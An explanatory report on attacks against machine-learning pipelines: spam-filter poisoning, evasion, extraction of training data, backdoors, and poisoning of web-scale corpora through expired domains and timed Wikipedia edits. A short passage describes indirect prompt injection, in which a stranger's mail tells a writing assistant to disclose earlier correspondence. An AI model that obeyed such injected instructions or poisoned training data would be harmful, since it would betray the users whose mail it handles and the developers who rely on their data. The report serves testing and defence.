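# Data poisoning, spam-filter evasion and extraction of confidential information: attacks on the machine-learning pipeline and how to test for them

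## The stages of a machine-learning pipeline and who attacks them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. A machine-learning system follows patterns that a training procedure found in examples, rather than rules that a programmer wrote, so a person who can add examples to the training data or study enough of the system's answers may be able to attack it without finding a bug in the code. Data poisoning means changing what a system learns by adding or altering its training data. Evasion means altering an input so that a trained system misclassifies it, without changing the system itself, as spammers do when they misspell the words that filters look for. Other attacks recover confidential information from a trained system, sometimes including whole passages of its training text.

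The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam classifiers. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. According to the taxonomy, nobody has such a proof for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, so the field relies heavily on testing, and developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice.

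### From collected data to served answers

A mail provider might run two machine-learning systems, a spam filter and a writing assistant. The spam filter scores every incoming message, and each week the provider retrains it on fresh mail, using the reports of users who mark messages as spam or move them back out of the spam folder. The writing assistant is a language model that drafts replies. Another company trained the model on a large part of the public web, and the provider downloaded it and trained it further on customers' mail.

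Both systems begin with collected data. The filter needs messages labelled as spam or legitimate, and users supply the labels by clicking a button. The language model needs a very large amount of text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers scrape this text from sources they do not control, and there is too much of it for any staff to read. Data preparation is another weak point. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, written at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, Smith and Ingram (2025) note that a compromised library could truncate text on its way to the training run.

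The provider then installs packages for training and serving, along with the downloaded model file. Some model file formats can run code on the machine that opens them, so an attacker who gets such a file accepted can run code there without needing a statistical attack on the model.

Training comes next. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. The loss measures how wrong the model's output is on an example, and training adjusts the parameters to bring the total loss down. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the common form:

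f* = argmin over f of [ Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f) ]

Here x is a message, y its true label (1 for spam, 0 for legitimate), f a candidate filter and ℓ the loss. The term ρ, weighted by λ, penalises complicated filters so that training does not fit the quirks of one batch of mail. Training selects f*, the filter with the lowest total. Every training message adds one term to the sum, whoever sent it. Many learning methods also assume that future mail will come from the same distribution as past mail. Barreno and colleagues treat the failure of this assumption as the crux of the problem, since an attacker with some control over past or future mail can easily break it.

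A language model is trained to predict the next token from the text before it. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is high when the token that came next had a low probability. Pretraining applies this objective to a very large general corpus. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour using example answers that people have written and their rankings of the model's own answers. The mail provider also fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a narrower collection, here its customers' mail. A model that can continue a customer's letter word for word has a very low loss on that letter, so the objective by itself does nothing to discourage memorisation.

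After training, the filter gives each message a score, say between 0 and 1, and the provider sets a classification threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, a message that scores 0.93 goes to the spam folder and one that scores 0.88 goes to the inbox. Spam that reaches the inbox is a false negative, and legitimate mail that lands in the spam folder is a false positive. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 would catch more spam but also send more legitimate mail to the spam folder. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the scores separate the two kinds of mail perfectly.

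Customers query the assistant by typing a request. The software combines the request with the provider's standing instructions (the system prompt) and often with the message the customer is replying to, and the model generates a response one token at a time. Spammers can query the filter too, though it reveals less information. A spammer with an account at the provider can send himself a message and see which folder it lands in.

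### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

Security engineers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Traditionally, the goal is to violate integrity, by making the system produce a wrong result that suits the attacker; availability, by keeping other people from using the system normally; or confidentiality, by obtaining information that the owner meant to keep secret. Vassilev and colleagues call the last goal "privacy" and include the theft of model parameters as well as personal data. For generative systems, such as the writing assistant, they add misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the output, for example to have the assistant write fraudulent letters.

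An attacker's knowledge ranges from black-box access, where he sees only the model's answers, to white-box access, where he also sees its parameters. Most real cases lie in between. For example, if a provider fine-tuned its assistant from a model that anyone can download, an outsider can inspect the original in full and lacks only the changes made by fine-tuning. White-box tests assume an unusually well-informed attacker to show how bad things could get. Barreno and colleagues similarly prefer to overestimate the attacker, assuming that he knows the training algorithm and often something about the training data.

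An attacker's capabilities are what they can write, read or query. The NIST taxonomy lists control of the training data, model, test-time inputs and source code, and the ability to send queries. For generative systems, it adds control of resources, such as web pages or documents, that the model takes in while running. It also lists a restriction, the "label limit", on the attacker's control over labels. For example, a spammer chooses the words of a message, but the recipient labels it. The spammer can get around this restriction by opening a thousand accounts and clicking the report button in each.

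In 1993, Kearns and Li proved a worst-case bound on how much attacker-controlled training data a learner can tolerate. As Barreno and colleagues restate it, an attacker with arbitrary control over a share ε/(1+ε) of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from keeping its error rate on new cases at or below ε. For a target of 1% errors, control of just under 1% of the examples is enough. The bound applies to one formal model of learning, which the filter and the assistant may not fit, but it shows why small poison rates deserve attention.

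The NIST taxonomy builds on a classification that Barreno's group sketched in 2006 and extended in the 2010 paper. A causative attack influences the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves the trained model alone and exploits its existing mistakes. Either may target integrity, by causing false negatives, or availability, usually by causing false positives. Either may also be targeted at one message or indiscriminate, which gives eight classes in all. Most have an obvious example in mail, but exploratory attacks on availability are harder to illustrate. The paper's example is a spammer who forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge campaign, so that bounced messages, holiday notices and angry replies flood the victim's inbox. This attack barely involves the filter's learned rules, and the paper reports that attacks of this class on learning components are uncommon.

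Barreno and colleagues also model the attacks as games in which the defender moves first by choosing a learning algorithm. In the exploratory game, the attacker then chooses how to generate the messages the filter will classify, and the defender is penalized for each misclassification. In the causative game, the attacker also chooses how to influence the training data, and therefore the filter itself.

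Vassilev and colleagues keep this split as training-time and deployment-time attacks, and further sort attacks by the type of system and the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. The two schemes classify some attacks differently. For example, a contractor might poison the filter so that one rival's bid goes to the spam folder. In the 2010 scheme, this is a targeted attack on availability because legitimate mail fails to arrive. In the NIST scheme, targeted poisoning is an attack on integrity because the system gives a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. The older scheme is more useful to a mail provider because it separates lost mail from admitted spam, which have very different consequences.

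### Attacks that are easy to confuse

Poisoning alters the data a filter is trained on, while evasion alters only the message it has to classify. The contractor in the last example might poison the filter by sending thousands of spam messages filled with the vocabulary of his rival's bid, so that the next training run associates those words with spam. A spammer who replaces a telltale word with a rarer synonym is trying to evade the filter without changing its parameters.

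A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An attacker might get messages containing an odd, harmless phrase into a spam filter's training data as legitimate mail, then put the phrase into real spam months later. An ordinary accuracy test would miss the backdoor because the test messages do not contain the phrase. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later inputs, although an attacker who controls the training code can plant one too.

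Attacks on confidentiality differ in what the attacker learns. In membership inference, someone who has a copy of a message learns whether it was in the assistant's training mail, typically because the model's loss on it is unusually low. This can be damaging if, for example, the training mail came from the patients of one clinic. In extraction, the attacker recovers content from the training mail, for example by typing the opening of a customer's message and having the assistant complete it with the customer's real telephone number.

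Model inversion reconstructs what is typical of the training data without recovering an exact record. If a law firm has its own spam filter and an outsider can see its scores, he might work out which names and phrases make a message look legitimate, and so learn who the clients are without reading any of the firm's mail. Smith and Ingram use the term differently, describing inversion as a way to steal training data and citing recognisable faces that researchers reconstructed from a facial recognition model.

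In model theft, the attacker copies the model itself. A spammer sends the filter many messages, records the verdicts and trains an imitation on them. Most of the literature calls this "model extraction", which is confusing because "extraction" as used above concerns training data. The copy can be useful without being exact. Vassilev and colleagues observe that theft is often a step towards other attacks. With a good copy on his own machine, the spammer can test disguised messages against known parameters without the provider seeing them.

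Prompt injection applies only to systems that follow instructions in text. For example, a stranger sends a customer a message that tells the writing assistant to include earlier correspondence in its reply. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, a weakness that Vassilev and colleagues compare to the flaw behind decades of attacks on databases. Prompt injection is not poisoning, because it does not change the model's parameters. The injection is direct when the customer types the overriding instruction himself and indirect when the instruction arrives in someone else's mail, in which case the customer is usually the victim.

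### A message that evades today and poisons tomorrow

These definitions depend on a clear separation between training and use, which the mail provider does not have. Suppose a spammer pads an advertisement for counterfeit watches with sentences from a school newsletter. On Monday the filter gives the message a score of 0.7, below the threshold, so it reaches the inbox. So far this is evasion, an exploratory attack on integrity that leaves the filter unchanged.

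If the customer files the message in a folder, the provider may count it as legitimate mail and include it in the weekly training run. The advertisement's words then become slightly less suspicious to the filter, so the next campaign needs less padding. If she reports it as spam, the label is correct, but the newsletter's words become slightly more suspicious, which makes the filter a little more likely to block the school's real newsletters. One message will rarely change a filter that trains on millions, but a campaign of many thousands might, even if the spammer didn't plan it.

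Barreno and colleagues describe an attacker who, before a spam campaign, sends harmless messages made from the words of the future spam. For example, the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" becomes "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", and a filter that scores single words cannot tell the two apart. Timing is difficult for the attacker because the provider has to retrain the filter on the harmless version before the campaign starts.

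Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice, but they record several large efforts around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of messages to try to poison Gmail's spam filter. They also cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in under 24 hours, and VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service to which someone submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to get that family misclassified. All three systems kept learning after release, and the attackers designed their inputs to exploit this.

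A tester therefore needs to measure both evasion and poisoning for a message like the padded advertisement. The tester can measure evasion by sending the message through the filter without retraining it. Measuring poisoning requires retraining the filter with and without a batch of such messages, then comparing the two versions' errors on other mail. A provider that runs only the first test will miss any damage caused by retraining on these messages.

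### The mail provider's threat table

A list of attacks becomes useful once the provider ties each one to the access it requires and the harm it would do. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for scoring such risks, does this by assigning each precondition of an attack a value between zero and one and multiplying the values, so that a single impossible condition brings the risk to zero. For example, an attack that needs the filter's numerical score has zero risk if the attacker sees only the final decision. The provider has to repeat the assessment for each kind of attacker, because an employee may be able to read filter scores that a spammer cannot.

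| Stage | Who can write there | What is at stake | Which test applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting mail and reports for the filter | Any sender; any user with a report button | Integrity (spam admitted) and availability (legitimate mail blocked) | Retrain with and without a known number of planted messages; compare both error rates |
| Collecting text for the assistant | Anyone whose web pages the model's developer scraped; anyone who writes to a customer | Integrity, through poison and backdoors; confidentiality of the mail | Check where data came from and whether it has changed; search for and remove secrets |
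| Installing packages and downloaded models | Package maintainers, model publishers, anyone who takes over their accounts | All three goals, including control of the provider's machines | Verify signatures and checksums; scan files; open them first on an isolated machine |
| Training | Staff, contractors and intruders with access to code or parameters | Integrity, above all through backdoors | Compare behaviour with and without suspected triggers; audit changes to code and parameters |
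| Judging incoming mail | Any sender | Integrity | Send disguised spam to a frozen filter and count the attempts allowed |
| Answering customers' queries | Any customer; any sender whose mail the assistant processes | Confidentiality of training mail and of mail in view; misuse | Plant unique strings before training and try to recover them; run membership-inference and prompt-injection tests |

An outsider with only a mail account can supply input at four of the six stages. Attacking the other two, installation and training, requires a compromised supplier or some access to the provider's own systems. Smith and Ingram argue that an attacker with such access will often find an ordinary intrusion more practical than a mathematical attack on the model.

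Published research covers the table unevenly. In Shapira and colleagues' collection of attacks from academic papers, more than 80% of the records concern integrity and 4% availability, and 56% of the publications deal with computer vision. These figures are approximate, because a language model extracted the records from the papers and a manual check of 50 gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. They also count papers, so they are weak evidence of how often attacks are carried out. Still, a provider worried mainly that customers will stop receiving legitimate mail will find far fewer published success rates than one worried about spam getting through, and will have to measure more of them itself.

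## How spam filters are poisoned through the mail they learn from

For filters that score single words, researchers have measured how much legitimate mail an attacker can get filtered out. The best-known filter they tested is SpamBayes, which is open source. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked it in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, partly because it was popular, with over 700,000 downloads. BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin use the same algorithm and differ mainly in how they split a message into words.

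### How the filter scores a word and a message

Robinson (2003), in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, set out the formulas, starting from a scheme by the programmer Paul Graham. For each word w, let b(w) be the share of the training spam that contains it and g(w) the share of the legitimate training mail that does. The raw score is

p(w) = b(w) / [ b(w) + g(w) ]

A score near 1 indicates spam, and a score near 0 indicates legitimate mail. The formula compares the share of spam messages that contain the word with the share of legitimate messages that do, so a word does not score higher merely because the recipient gets nine spam messages for every legitimate one.

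Rare words cause trouble here. A word that has appeared in a single message, a spam, gets a raw score of 1, as if it proved something. Robinson therefore mixes the raw score with a prior guess:

f(w) = [ s·x + n·p(w) ] / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score assumed for a word that does not appear in the training messages, and s is the weight of that assumption. Robinson suggests starting with s = 1 and x = 0.5. The word from the single spam message then scores 0.75, and the assumed score has less and less effect as n grows.

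To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, those whose scores lie furthest from 0.5, and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling independent significance tests:

H = 1 − F( −2 Σ ln f(w) )

S = 1 − F( −2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)) )

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, where k is the number of words used. The logarithm of a number near 0 is large and negative, so a few words that score 0.01 make the first sum very large, which drives F towards 1 and H towards 0. Words that score close to 1 do the same to S. The final score I is therefore near 0 for typical legitimate mail and near 1 for typical spam. (SpamBayes' own documentation, *Background Reading*, swaps the letters H and S.) If a message contains strong evidence of both kinds, H and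 S are both close to 0 and I is near 0.5. Robinson's example is a spam message that a friend forwards in a conversation about spam.

By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if its score I is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Some mail programs move unsure messages to a separate folder, and others leave them in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues consider an unsure label on legitimate mail nearly as bad as a false positive, because the user either has to search another folder or gets no help from the filter.

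### Twenty poisoned messages

Suppose the provider's filter has trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages. The word "pallet" appears in 50 of the legitimate messages and none of the spam, so its raw score is 0 and its smoothed score is 0.5/51, or about 0.01. An attacker sends 20 junk messages that contain the word, and the recipients report them as spam. The word now appears in 20 of 1,020 spam messages, which raises its raw score to 0.282. With n = 70, the smoothed score becomes (0.5 + 70 × 0.282)/71, or about 0.28. "Pallet" is still evidence that a message is legitimate, but its contribution to the sum in H drops from 9.2 to 2.5.

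One word seldom decides a verdict, so the attacker puts many into each message. Take a supplier's quotation containing ten words with the same history as "pallet", along with five that advertisers also like, such as "price" and "discount", each scoring 0.9. If the attacker's messages contain all ten business words, the formulas give these results:

| Poisoned messages filed as spam | Poison rate | Score of each business word | Score of the quotation | Verdict |
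|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.01 | 0.10 | legitimate |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.28 | 0.59 | unsure |
| 100 | 4.8% | 0.64 | 0.97 | spam |

The table keeps the scores of the five advertising words fixed at 0.9, although each extra spam message without them lowers those scores very slightly. A quotation with no advertising words would reach only 0.10 after 20 poisoned messages and would still arrive. Mail that already looks a little like advertising stops arriving first.

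An attacker who wants legitimate mail blocked can work within the "label limit" of the NIST taxonomy, because the customers who report the attacker's messages correctly label them as spam.

### Early tests of "Bayesian poisoning"

In the early 2000s, people who wrote about spam used "Bayesian poisoning" for any attack that adds innocent words to spam, including attacks that only evade the filter. Opinions on whether it worked tended to follow commercial interest. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that two companies selling other kinds of filter called it effective, while Paul Graham and a company selling a Bayesian filter said it was not.

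Graham-Cumming, who worked on the word-scoring filter POPFile, presented two attacks on it in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and POPFile let through only 0.04% of the altered messages. The second used a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender see when someone has opened the message. He trained a second filter on the words in the messages that got through, and after sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past POPFile. Turning off remote images defeats this method. Both attacks aimed to get spam delivered, so they provide little evidence about the loss of legitimate mail.

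They did raise the question of whether an outsider can guess a person's vocabulary. Graham had argued that the most innocent words, such as friends' names and terms from work, differ for each recipient and that spammers cannot know them. In a newsgroup post, *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported checking this on himself. His filter associated around 40% of the uncommon words found near his email address on public pages purely with legitimate mail. He is only one man, with an unusually public life, but a company that publishes its product names and staff list is in much the same position.

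Graham-Cumming's 2006 review also describes tests by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who put common English words into the spam used for training. In one test, the filter's precision (the share of flagged messages that really are spam) fell from 84% to 67%, so a third of the messages it flagged were legitimate. In another, precision fell from 94% to 84%.

Graham-Cumming's new attack tried to make the filter more lenient. He fed it spam messages whose body was a single random eight-letter string. Each message increases the total amount of spam without adding to the count of any real spam word, so b(w) falls for every real spam word. The filter retrained on every message, using its own classification as the label. With 100 one-word messages for each real spam, the share of spam it caught fell from 99.80% to under 97%. The attacker had to send 341,700 messages to get 101 delivered, and the filter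 also got slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to defeat.

### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Two years later, Nelson and colleagues needed about a hundred messages for their attack. They imagined an organisation that regularly retrains one filter on all its users' mail, as the mail provider does. The attacker writes the message bodies but has little control over the headers, and the filter trains on every attack message as spam.

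In SpamBayes, a word's score does not depend on the other words in a message, and raising any word's score never lowers the message's final score, I. Adding another word to an attack message therefore never weakens the attack. If the attacker knows nothing about the victim's mail, his best attack message contains every possible word. The dictionary attack approximates this with an English dictionary. If he knows exactly which message he wants blocked, he needs to include only the words in that message. This is the focused attack, which a contractor could use to block a rival's bid.

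Nelson and colleagues ran their experiments on the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) 2005 spam corpus, which contains 92,189 messages and takes its legitimate mail from the archive of the energy company Enron. In the main dictionary tests, they trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and measured errors on mail held out of training. One version of the attack used the 98,568 words of a spell-checker's dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, a poison rate of 1%, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping such a filter on.

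The paper qualifies the 1% figure by noting that each attack message is very long. At a 2% poison rate, the Usenet messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original training mail together. A provider that checked message length would therefore spot the attack at once, even though the number of messages is small.

For the focused attack, Nelson and colleagues randomly chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and started with 5,000 clean training messages. The simulated attacker guessed each word of a target with a fixed probability. When he guessed 30% of the words and sent 300 messages, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. (The paper gives 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.) When he guessed half the words and sent only 100 messages, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. At best, a well-informed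 attacker kept the target out of the inbox in 90% of cases.

A partial guess works because the spam scores of the words the attacker includes usually rise a good deal, while the scores of those he misses fall only slightly as the total amount of spam grows. Twenty targets are too few for precise percentages, and a filter that also weighs the sender's history might have let some of them through. Nelson and colleagues point out that SpamAssassin uses its learned word scores as only one part of a larger system.

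### Two defences, and what got past them

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) tests a message before the filter trains on it. The defender randomly draws 20 messages from the training pool as a training set and another 50 as a validation set. One filter trains on the 20 messages and a second on the same 20 plus the message being tested. The defender compares their errors on the validation set, repeats the comparison with four more random draws, and averages the results. If the added message makes the filter markedly worse, the defender leaves it out of training.

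Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. It caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while each ordinary spam message reduced it by an average of at most 4.4. That gap is fairly narrow, and they describe the experiment as preliminary. An attacker could presumably reduce the harm each message does by splitting the dictionary across shorter messages, but would then have to send more of them.

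RONI failed completely against the focused attack because that attack affects a message that has yet to arrive, and the validation set holds only past mail. When the paper reached the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested that RONI might still be worth implementing against the less targeted attack. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he already did something similar by intuition when training his filter by hand.

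The dynamic threshold defence leaves the poisoned messages in and moves the cut-offs. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as those of legitimate mail, and if all the scores moved up together, their order would stay the same and new cut-offs could still separate the two kinds. The defender trains a filter on half of the training set and uses it to score the other half. For each possible cut-off t, he calculates

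u(t) = A / (A + B)

where A is the number of spam messages scoring below t and B the number of legitimate messages scoring above it. If 30 spam messages score below 0.4 and 570 legitimate ones score above it, u(0.4) is 0.05. The defender sets the lower cut-off where u equals 0.05 and the upper one where it equals 0.95, or uses 0.10 and 0.90 for a narrower unsure band.

With these cut-offs, the filter never marked legitimate mail as spam at any tested strength of dictionary attack, and it marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked nearly all spam as unsure, even at a 1% poison rate. The attack had shifted the scores unevenly, and the scores of spam and legitimate mail now overlapped. Customers would keep their legitimate mail but have to sort spam by hand again, which would suit a spammer who wants his advertisements read.

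### Mass reports at Gmail

These experiments ran on archived mail, but attackers have also used the report buttons of large webmail services. In *The War Against Spam*, an early account, Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain that Gmail kept a running reputation score for each sending address and domain, based on automatic verdicts and users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Gmail immediately labelled mail from senders with very low reputations as spam. The engineers also relied heavily on user reports to train their classification rules.

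Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, describe bots that took over webmail accounts and used them to mark incoming spam as "not spam". *Spam or ham?* calls this a vote gaming attack and notes that it lets the spammers' addresses keep sending for longer. The attacker here can falsify labels, which Nelson and colleagues assumed their attacker could not do.

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research team, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate to throw off Gmail's filter. He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. His account is good first-hand evidence that attackers try this, but he does not say whether any attempt shifted the filter. Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so shifting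 one component would not necessarily have changed how Gmail classified a message.

### Checks for a filter that retrains on reports

The mail provider has to decide whose judgements become training labels and how to label messages whose recipients click nothing. Taylor and colleagues warn that users only correct mistakes, and many don't do even that. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam and the provider counts every unreported message as legitimate, most copies of that spam enter training with the wrong label. A customer's reply is better evidence than silence that a message was welcome. Account age gives only limited protection, because a stolen account may have years of honest use behind it.

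Bursztein recommends that no small group of users or internet addresses should supply a large part of the training data. A provider can cap the number of examples each user contributes, or give each further report from the same user less weight. With a cap of one report per week, an attacker would need 100 accounts to submit 100 false labels in a week. This is only a modest obstacle, because Taylor and colleagues saw spammers use programs to create thousands of accounts. Caps on reporters also don't stop the dictionary attack, in which honest customers supply the labels. To counter that attack, the provider needs to cap how much any one sender, or any batch of near-identical messages, can add to the training data, and limit how many different words the filter learns from one message.

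Before a retrained filter goes live, Bursztein advises running it beside the old one on the same traffic and comparing their verdicts. He also recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal mail that every new version must classify correctly. The normal mail should include messages that the filter could mistake for spam, such as invoices, quotations and newsletters that share some vocabulary with advertising. The attacks and normal mail must come from the same period. Some early SpamBayes users trained on current spam and old legitimate mail, and the filter quickly learned to treat a 2001 date as a sign that a message was safe.

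The size of the golden set also matters. In Graham-Cumming's baseline test, the filter wrongly flagged 0.06% of legitimate mail, or about four messages out of 6,658. At that rate, a golden set of 1,000 legitimate messages would contain less than one error on average, and the provider could not tell a doubling of the error rate from chance. The provider will learn more by comparing each message's score under the old and new filters, because scores change before verdicts do. Ten poisoned messages, half the number in the example above, would already raise the score of the supplier's quotation well above its original 0.10.

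Testing the filters on past mail will not reveal a focused attack on a message that has not been written yet. The provider can partly address this by drafting messages its customers expect to receive next, such as bids that follow a standard template, and scoring those under both filters as well. If the scores jump, the provider can check the newest spam reports that contain the template's words.

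## How poisoned material enters web-scale training data

Anyone can reach the mail provider's spam filter by sending mail. The language model behind the writing assistant is harder to reach, because its developer chose which parts of the web to train on. Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker's examples are already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to get such examples in, split-view poisoning and frontrunning poisoning.

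### Buying an address on the list

A dataset of several billion images is expensive to store, and handing out copies may breach copyright or privacy rules. Maintainers therefore often publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the images themselves. Whoever controls an address can change the image there after the maintainers have indexed it.

Split-view poisoning exploits this through expired domain names. When an owner stops paying for a domain, anyone can buy it. The attacker buys one that appears in the list and serves their own images at the old addresses. They can't change the captions, because the list stores them.

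Carlini and colleagues studied ten such datasets, three of labelled faces and seven of captioned images. In 2022 they looked up every domain to see which had expired, then worked out how many images an attacker could control by buying the cheapest domains per image. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
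|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| FaceScrub | 0.1 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |

For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. For $1,000, the paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% across the ten datasets, slightly higher than the figures in its table. Older datasets contain more expired domains, but new ones have some too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

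The attack affects only people who download the images after an attacker buys the domain. To count such downloads, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset, answered every image request with an error and logged the requests. In six months they saw more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also tested whether so few images would affect a model. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they picked ten unrelated images and gave each one a false label, such as "apple". For each, they found 1,000 captions containing that label and replaced the pictures beside them with the chosen image, a poison rate of 0.00025%. The model they trained on this copy gave six of the ten images their false labels. A similar attack made a safety filter flag nine of ten harmless images as obscene. Ten targets per attack is a small sample, but the result shows that an attacker can succeed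 without writing any captions.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had done this in practice. In Conceptual Captions 3M, the only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement.

### Editing just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site and instead publishes snapshots, which many developers train models on. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but any vandalism present when the snapshot software copies an article stays in that snapshot permanently.

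Frontrunning poisoning means timing an edit to land in this gap. The software copied English Wikipedia twice a month, in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could use one snapshot to predict when it would reach each article in the next, usually to within about 30 minutes. An attacker who edits too early gives volunteers time to revert the edit, and one who edits too late misses the snapshot. The share of edits that get in is

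A = (1/N) Σ bᵢ(1 − rᵢ)

where N is the number of articles, bᵢ is 1 if the edit to article i comes before the copy and 0 if it comes after, and rᵢ is the probability that someone reverts the edit first. The researchers estimated rᵢ from 18 months of past edits and made none of their own. With the best timing, A was 6.5%. Wikipedia would block an account that tried this on every article, so the figure is more useful as the average chance that a single edit gets in. An attacker who cares about one article can also try again at the next snapshot.

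They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages, and 22 of them were easier to poison than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Developers of models for smaller languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia because they have less other text.

### Publishing openly and waiting for crawlers

Attackers can also publish their own pages and wait for crawlers to find them. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds roughly 2 billion pages in each release. The best-documented attempt to fill it with propaganda is the Pravda network, which Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes as about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to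 spread propaganda via chatbots*.

The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic, but its article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers only to a "potential intent" to influence chatbots. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), it reports that the archive held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if a single release contained all of these articles, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

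A small share of the whole archive can still be a large share of one language. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large, filtered training corpus, for state media. They counted all state media, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. State media made up 0.19% of the English pages in 2025 but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages. Among the English state-media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent publishers blocked crawlers, not because anyone poisoned the data.

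Other campaigns are protests against the AI industry. Artists use a tool called Nightshade to alter images slightly before posting them. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* explains that an altered picture looks almost the same to people but is harder for an AI system to learn from. The article gives no measured effect on a commercial model. The OpenCLIP experiment by Carlini and colleagues makes such an effect plausible, but they replaced whole pictures rather than altering them subtly.

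Poison Fountain began in January 2026. Its organisers ask website owners to link to pages of corrupted text for AI crawlers to collect, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026). Futurism reports that the project's members work for major US AI companies, but that claim comes from one anonymous source. Neither account reports a measured effect on any model.

### Retrieval is not training

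Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a chatbot that cites a false page may never have trained on it. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. That is too soon for a developer to have trained a new model on the article, so retrieval is by far the more likely explanation, despite the post's title.

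Reports about the Pravda network often blur the distinction between training data and the data chatbots retrieve when they answer. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. Meduza's headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), refers to training data, but the NewsGuard passage quoted in the article is about "the retrieved data of artificial intelligence chatbots".

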